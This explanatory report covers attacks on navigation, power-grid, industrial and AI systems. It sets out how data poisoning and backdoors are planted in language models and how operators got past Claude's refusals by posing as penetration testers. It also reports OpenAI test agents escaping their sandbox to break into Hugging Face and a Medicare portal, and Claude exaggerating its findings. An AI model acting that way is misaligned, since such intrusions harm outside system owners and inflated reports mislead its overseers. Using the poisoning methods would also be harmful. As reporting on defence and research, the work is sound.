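Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, lets receivers authenticate its civilian signals. Each satellite attaches a short code to its navigation data and releases the key for checking it a little later. A forger can't compute the right code in time because he doesn't yet have the key. The receiver can use a digital signature to confirm that the key is genuine.

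This protects the content of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, so an attacker can still mislead it by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late with their codes intact. Signing AIS messages would leave a similar gap. It would make faking a warship that doesn't exist much harder, but a real ship with a spoofed GPS receiver would unknowingly sign its false position.

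Inertial systems can expose a sudden jump in GPS position, since no airliner travels 300 km in a few seconds. But their errors grow over time, so a slow enough spoof may look like normal drift. If the software uses GPS to correct the inertial system, the spoof can corrupt the inertial system too. The European Space Agency is developing a cockpit tool called JASPER to warn pilots of suspicious signals, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026).

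The best evidence that the warships were invented came from satellite images, which don't depend on AIS messages. Coastal radar could provide a similar independent check for the strait system, unless the attacker also faked the radar echoes.

### Power grids and the check that adds up

False GPS time can harm power grids, because some grid instruments use GPS time to compare voltage angles at distant places. In a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. Attackers can also falsify the meter readings themselves, which is called false data injection.

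A control centre has more meters than it strictly needs, so it can check them against each other. It describes the readings as

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown state of the grid, such as its voltage angles, and e the meters' random errors. The matrix H describes how the state determines the readings and depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then measures the mismatch between z and Hx̂. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the computer raises an alarm.

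Suppose two equally reliable meters measure the same flow, and both correctly read 100. If an attacker changes one reading to 120, the best estimate becomes 110 and each reading differs from it by 10, which may set off the alarm. If the attacker changes both to 120, the estimate becomes 120 and both readings match it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on a whole grid. The attacker picks the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

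(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings leave the mismatch between the readings and the estimate unchanged, so they will pass the check if the true readings did. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to change only 10 to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. But the attacker also had to know H, the matrix that relates the grid's state to its meter readings, which is hard to obtain, and to alter the readings before the control centre used them. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid, but later researchers extended the attack to the full nonlinear equations.

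A learned detector can catch some of these attacks because readings that satisfy the equations may still look unlike those it was trained on. But an attacker can hide the attack from the detector with a further small change, much as altered pixels hide a ship. That change must also have the form Hc, or the older check may catch it. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) note in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that training a detector on such attacks helps against fixed attacks but not against attackers who adapt.

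Their own defence uses a changing group of detectors, so an attack designed to fool one is less likely to fool them all. In simulations it detected adapted attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99% when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some lines, which makes the attacker's copy of H outdated.

In the two-meter example, suppose the operator adjusts the lines so that the second meter should read 10% more than the first. The true readings are now 100 and 110. An attacker who still adds 20 to both produces readings of 120 and 130, which differ from the best estimate by about 1.0 and 0.9. These mismatches are no longer zero, but they are small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. This is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found: changing the lines works on its own only if the changes are large, and large changes make the grid more expensive to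 run.

Keeping H secret may also protect grids less than it used to. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes attacks in which a neural network learns from old meter readings how to generate believable false ones, without an explicit model of the grid. Researchers have carried out such attacks successfully on a standard test grid with 118 nodes, though often by also giving the neural network current measurements. The paper's test checks for a lack of natural noise in the generated readings. An attacker who knew of this test could try adding noise, but the wrong kind might set off the older check.

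A detector that caught 99% of attacks would also be of limited use if it raised too many false alarms. If it misjudged 1% of normal readings, a control centre that made an estimate every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day. Encrypted, tamper-proof meters prevent the attack more directly but cost more, though an operator needn't protect every meter. If one of the two meters in the example is secure, an attacker can falsify only the other, and the mismatch of 10 returns.

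## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

A false meter reading can cause a detector to make a single error. If the detector is later trained on that reading, the attacker may also change how it classifies future readings. This is called data poisoning. The attacker controls some of the training examples but not the training itself, and so has to choose examples by anticipating how they will affect the trained detector.

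Let D stand for the owner's genuine data and D′ for the examples the attacker adds. The owner trains a model on both and ends up with the parameters

θ*(D′) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D′, θ)

where L is the average error over all the examples. If A measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants, the attacker looks for

the D′ that minimises A(θ*(D′))

Suppose a simple ship classifier averages the lengths of the vessels in each class and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. With 100 trawlers averaging 30 metres and some frigates averaging 130, the boundary is at 80 metres. A neighbouring navy that wants its 100-metre corvette to pass for a trawler has to move the boundary past 100 metres, which means raising the trawlers' average above 70. It could do this by adding 101 false trawlers of 110 metres each, or 51 of 150 metres, though an engineer is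 more likely to notice a 150-metre trawler. A deep network can learn exceptions without changing how it classifies every other ship, so far fewer false examples may be enough.

Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate overall. Random wrong labels are a poor way to do this, because large networks tolerate a lot of them, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The owner is also likely to notice a drop in accuracy. An attack on chosen inputs, such as the corvette, aims to cause a particular mistake and leave the other answers unchanged. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger instead of a particular ship. He might label pictures of warships with an orange stripe as trawlers, and any warship painted with the stripe could later pass as a trawler. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language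 Models* (2026), a survey, lists faint visual patterns, particular words and even writing styles as triggers.

### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get false examples into a large dataset. The LAION-400M dataset lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have let them expire. Anyone can buy one of these domains and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

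An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domain names for $60 a year. Even when COYO-700M was first released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought domains covering 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000 in total, because the pictures had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains had expired by then. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures from these domains, so they didn't harm anyone's model.

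To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They could not alter the captions, so they chose pictures whose captions already suited the attack. About 60% of the time, the model gave a target picture the wrong label they had chosen. In a second test, they made an image safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

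Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Twice a month, Wikipedia copies the whole encyclopedia, article by article in a fixed order, and developers train models on these copies. An attacker can predict when the copying program will reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. The copy keeps the false text even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and concede that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

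The researchers checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used expired domain names in this way and found none. The closest match was a domain trader serving advertisements.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the share of training data they corrupted. This implied that larger models should be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

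The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team trained each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

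The researchers then gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

One likely reason is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't counteract the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

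In these 72 models, the trigger produced only gibberish. Anthropic describes the backdoors as "simple" and the behaviours as "low-stakes". But in smaller tests, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and made two chatbots comply with harmful requests by poisoning data in the later fine-tuning stage. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

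ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", but the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. The experiment also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What the 2026 experiments add

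An attacker who posts poisoned text online can't be sure that it will reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for public comments under web articles. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web archive. Inserting false comments into stored copies of these pages, they found that 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text and 5.5% of those survived the usual filters. Multiplied together, these give

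0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting makes feasible. But the comments averaged about 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. The estimate also comes from one set of filters. Text in online advertisements never reached the training data at all, because the archive doesn't store it.

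*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive clean training and make an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer.

One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which someone at Anthropic might type in an ordinary request. This trigger activated the backdoor on 92.7% of prompts in the model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. The other trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. It worked on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran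 the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. The 92.7% figure could therefore mean that the agent ran the command in only about 8% of tries on average, although the true rate may be much higher. The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the training data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. In a run with twenty times as many, it worked on only 0.8%, so chance clearly affected these results.

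The two 2026 papers disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. At the highest poisoning rate, preferences shifted by about 19 percentage points in models of all sizes before clean fine-tuning. Afterward, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. A command tied to a trigger may survive clean training better than a general preference does, because clean data rarely includes the trigger. Neither team tested models above 4 billion parameters, so neither trend may hold for the largest commercial models.

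An attacker can also target the later stages of training, which use much less data. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss in *Trained to betray* (2026) how poisoned datasets and saved models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

### Slow poisoning of a system that keeps learning

Many industrial detectors never stop learning, because pumps wear out and demand changes with the seasons. Suppose a water plant monitors the level in a tank with a detector that keeps a running baseline. After each reading, it calculates

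new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × reading

and it raises an alarm if a reading is 10 centimetres or more above the baseline. An attacker who controls the sensor always reports a level 9 centimetres above the current baseline. Each reading then raises the baseline by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 centimetres. After 50 readings, the baseline has risen by 45 centimetres with no alarm, and the next reading can be 54 centimetres too high. The pumps might then stop filling a tank that is nearly empty. Had the attacker reported that level at the start, the alarm would have gone off at once.

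Giving each new reading a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would make the attack take ten times as long. It would also make the detector ten times slower to adapt to real changes, which would cause more false alarms.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, showed that the same idea works on neural networks. Their detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when the readings stay too far from the reconstruction. It periodically retrains on recent readings that caused no alarm. The attacker solves the two-level problem under two extra conditions. The poisoned readings must not set off the alarm, and the retrained detector must not start raising alarms about normal readings, which would make operators suspicious.

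The attack succeeded on both artificial data and data from a real industrial system, but the researchers assumed the attacker knew the detector's parameters and when it would retrain. They justified this assumption by arguing that states are often behind attacks on industrial plants. An attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule can inject the false readings repeatedly, but has to keep control of the sensor for longer.

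Some plants could add a drift detector, which checks whether recent data still resemble the original training data. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) warns that an attacker may change the readings slowly enough to get past the detector too.

### Text planted for chatbots to find

Many chatbots search the web or a collection of documents before they answer. An attacker can poison these sources without changing the model's parameters. The planted text only has to make a false claim and match the question well enough for the search to select it. Unlike a prompt injection, it doesn't need to contain instructions.

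Such a system typically gives the model only a handful of passages, so a few closely matching ones can crowd out everything else, however large the collection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. If the coastguard's assistant summarised the local news each morning, five false articles about a neighbour's naval exercise might be enough to get it into the summary. The owner can undo the damage by deleting the articles, which is much easier than retraining a model.

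The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, according to ExecutiveGov. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. These citations show that the network's articles reach chatbots, but not that the articles changed the models' training. A chatbot may also cite a page to dispute it.

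### What this means for military classifiers

Carlini, Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues poisoned civilian models. They showed that a few planted examples can make an image model mislabel a chosen picture, and that a backdoor in a small language model can survive further training on clean data. The claim that a hostile state could do the same to a navy's ship classifier is inferred from these results. An ExecutiveGov article promoting a defence conference describes training data as a possible route into defence AI.

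The argument is weakest for a classifier trained only on the navy's own pictures. An attacker could alter those pictures only through an insider, a dishonest contractor or a break-in. The attacker could also sail misleadingly painted ships past the navy's cameras, but the navy would still choose the labels for the pictures.

It is stronger when the navy starts from a public model and fine-tunes it on secret pictures, which saves money and time. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on clean data may leave a backdoor in place, although they tested language models, not image classifiers. Armed forces also use commercial language models directly. The Pentagon offers several through a platform called GenAI.mil, and their developers train them partly on public web pages.

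### Provenance records and filters

A dataset's makers can record a fingerprint of each picture. Like a model file's fingerprint, it reveals later changes but not corruption that was already there. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the makers of six of the ten datasets published fingerprints. Software that checks these fingerprints stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects many pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of those that didn't match had probably just been resized or compressed.

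Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a day, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would protect 89.5% of them from malicious edits timed to be copied. It could also wait a day before releasing each copy and apply any corrections trusted editors made during that time. Articles with few readers would still be at risk. For the wider web, the researchers suggest trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many sites, but a state that runs a large network of websites could get round this.

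Ordinary data filters remove badly written text but not well-written lies. Graf and colleagues found that their false comments passed the filters almost as often as genuine ones (5.5% against 7.2%). Having a model rewrite the text before training removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. A filter would also have to be nearly perfect. If it removed 99% of the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main test, 5,000 would remain, twice as many as in the run where the backdoor still worked occasionally. Removing all comments would block the route Graf and colleagues used, but it would also remove genuine discussions.

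### Trigger searches and frozen reference models

An owner who can't clean the data can look for a backdoor in the finished model. Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. Three words from a list of 10,000 can form a trillion combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand a second. Getting close to the trigger may not help either, because Souly and colleagues' backdoored models usually behaved normally when given a similar phrase. Search programs therefore look inside the model for signs of tampering. They need its parameters and some clean data, so a customer who can only send questions to a commercial model can't use them. The owner also has to know what harmful behaviour to look for, because a test for gibberish would miss a model that labels striped warships as trawlers.

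A frozen reference is more useful against slow poisoning. The water plant could keep the original baseline and add a second alarm for any reading more than 20 centimetres above it. The attacker's fourteenth reading, at 20.7 centimetres, would set off this alarm. But a real change in the plant could also set it off. Kravchik and colleagues cite a test plant that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. After such a change, engineers have to update the reference, and if the attack has already begun, they may copy the false readings into it.

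A language model may have no clean version to freeze, because its training data can be poisoned from the start. Comparing models from two suppliers only partly solves this, since both may have trained on the same web pages. Hu and colleagues therefore favour checking an agent's actions before they take effect, along with limited permissions and human approval, which also help against prompt injection. The water plant has a simpler option, since a technician who reads the tank level by eye once a week would notice an error of 54 centimetres, whatever the detector had learned.

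## Attackers who use AI to break into systems

An outsider who wants to falsify a water plant's tank readings usually has to get into the plant's network first, and AI can now do much of that work. In the cases below, a person directed the AI to attack, although AI agents have also broken into systems without being told to.

In most intrusions, the attacker surveys the target's computers, finds a weakness, gets in, uses stolen passwords or keys to reach other machines, and picks out the data worth taking. Hackers have long used programs to automate single steps, such as scanning for known flaws. An AI agent can carry out the steps in sequence, because when one fails it can read the error message and try something else.

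### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

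Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Most of the hacking tools were free and widely available.

| Stage | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
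| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding flaws | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested ways to exploit them | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Using stolen credentials | Worked out which accounts opened which systems | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Sorting stolen data | Searched databases and ranked the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

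Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. That share is a poor measure of who was in control, because people made the most important decisions, though these took them little time. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Even with the shortest AI run and the longest review, one person could have supervised six such intrusions at once.

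Checking the AI's claims probably took longer. Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's account is also hard to check because it names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could look for.

### The Mexican water utility

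In January 2026, attackers used Claude against a water utility in Mexico. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the AI helped them identify monitoring interfaces, but they failed to breach the operational controls. The case suggests that AI can help outsiders recognise industrial equipment, even if they cannot then take control of it.

In the study in the headline, which tested only planning, the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the best non-American one did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access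 they did not have.

### ARTEX and the warnings of November 2026

In July 2026 a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which an owner lets testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX directs several agents and works with whichever language model the user connects. Its author withdrew it in October because of widespread abuse, but copies still circulate.

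On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others. Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers evidently don't need the models that write the best plans. The models they used are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw no guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing.

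The largest case in the warning began in October, when attackers compromised the software supplier ConnectWise. Some reports said they gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 environments, but the FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, or about 7%. In another campaign, a Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, or under 5%. Even if these minimums are close to the true totals, a low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try thousands of targets with little effort.

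iAfrica also reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. A bank that finds traces of ARTEX therefore can't tell from the tool alone whether a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service has broken in.

Google Threat Intelligence Group warned on 16 November that it had found an unprotected server running a program called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, identifies the flaw that was fixed, writes an attack and runs it against sites that may not have installed the patch. The server held stolen data, and the victims appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites. Someone still had to build the program, connect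 it to AI models and launch it. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each break-in, but exploit_agent needed no human approval between studying a software update and attacking.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed on 30 November with an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. As MeriTalk notes, CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name any of the federal agencies, so the alert doesn't show how common these attacks are or how much damage they did.

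### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break through it.

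| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first two results, and Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) gives the count of 12. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

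A model that succeeds 12 times in a row might still fail sometimes. One with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would have about a one in twenty chance of doing so (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). All 12 attempts were also on the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results.

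The latest test on industrial equipment comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. From a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. This is a much stronger result than the failed attack in Mexico, but the models were probably newer and the conditions were different, so the comparison can't show how much AI improved in between.

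Zero Energy had no human defenders, so the models could make noise without anyone disconnecting a machine or changing a stolen password partway through the attack. This matters because current attack tools are noisy. But defenders also need time to react. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes security researcher Florian Roth as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down a production system can take an hour. A team that slow could still interrupt a five-hour attack if it noticed the intruder early, but it would be far too late to stop one that reached the control network in 16 minutes.

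Peter Haigh of the UK's NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test may therefore understate how hard it is to attack a bank that monitors its network day and night, but not how hard it is to attack a small utility whose network nobody monitors.

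### How much has changed?

CISA states that the new tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC reached a similar view after such attacks began to rise in September 2026, knocking out some services and breaching some systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the weaknesses the attackers used, including default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Many attackers ran the tools on cheap open models or on models accessed through illegal resellers, some of whom sell stolen AI accounts.

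Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, found no fully automated attack among the incidents its team analysed. This is consistent with GTG-1002, where people approved the main steps. Google's discovery of exploit_agent shows that at least one attacker has automated the break-in itself, but a single server is weak evidence that many others have.

AI's part in the 2026 attacks on American water systems is disputed. In some towns hackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. American officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of industrial device that played a key role in those attacks. But experts interviewed in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) said AI mainly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. One of them, Markus Mueller of the security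 company Nozomi Networks, said attackers might once have had to obtain such a device or study its manuals.

The script shows that the suspected Iranian hackers used AI, but they might have managed without it because they had studied this equipment for years. If Iran was responsible, the attacks are also a poor example of peacetime hacking, because the United States had attacked Iran that February.

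The sceptics are right about most known incidents, but their evidence comes from past attacks, many of which used cheap models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in the Zero Energy tests, AISI saw the two Astra models do original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. If attackers get models that can do this and lack safeguards, they may no longer depend on leaked passwords and old flaws.

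Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, Help Net Security reports. The increase may be an early sign that attackers are using AI to find flaws, but the count doesn't show how many of these flaws AI found.

The speed and scale of AI attacks also matter in themselves. Skilled hackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, so a small waterworks could hope that nobody would study its forgotten supplier portal. Roth argues that cheap AI agents remove this protection. The FBI likewise found ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems.

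### AI in defence, and the trouble with fast patching

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software and sort through alarms. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large volume of data from the GTG-1002 case. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that defenders will have to adopt agents or risk falling behind, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Google sells such agents, but his argument is reasonable when an intrusion takes minutes.

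However, NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do. One reason is probably that mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next target, while a utility whose agent wrongly disconnects a pump may leave a town without water.

A published patch reveals where the flaw was, so programs such as exploit_agent can more easily attack systems whose owners delay installing it. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. But a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, and officials have linked some outages to rushed patching.

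Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of stopping a plant's pumps, and a day of testing would reveal the problem. If a break-in would do as much damage as a stoppage, the plant should test first only if the chance of a break-in during that day is below 2%. Faster attackers raise that chance, so testing becomes harder to justify. When an owner can't patch at once, CISA suggests taking the equipment off the internet or protecting it in some other way.

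AI also creates extra work for defenders. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

Defenders can take advantage of the attackers' haste. The NCSC recommends planting honeytokens, such as false passwords, where no legitimate user would look. An agent that tries everything it finds is likely to use one and set off an alarm, and may waste time on the decoy. This will work less well if attackers' tools become stealthier, as Google expects.

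Owners can also shorten the hour that Roth describes. CISA advises them to decide in advance who may disconnect which systems, and to rehearse doing so. A water utility could authorise the night engineer to cut the link between the office network and the pump controls without calling a manager, if the pumps can run safely without it.

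## AI agents that entered other people's systems without orders

In 2026 several AI developers found that their agents had broken into outside systems during training or testing. Unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, no human operator had chosen the victims. Developers call it misalignment when a model does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in the software meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. The agents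 also took private source code and did much of the work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Reuters' *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI recognised its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the hack on 16 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI later said that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, which fits the Reuters story well.

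By 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test environment, and an internal team had noticed. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes even earlier activity, which the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered. From 13 May, agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and apparently used them to test the site's defences, though nobody found evidence that they got in. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

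Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis is therefore a useful outside check on the attack, but it does not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings in May.

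### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the agency Services Australia that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. It also read parts of the site's internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

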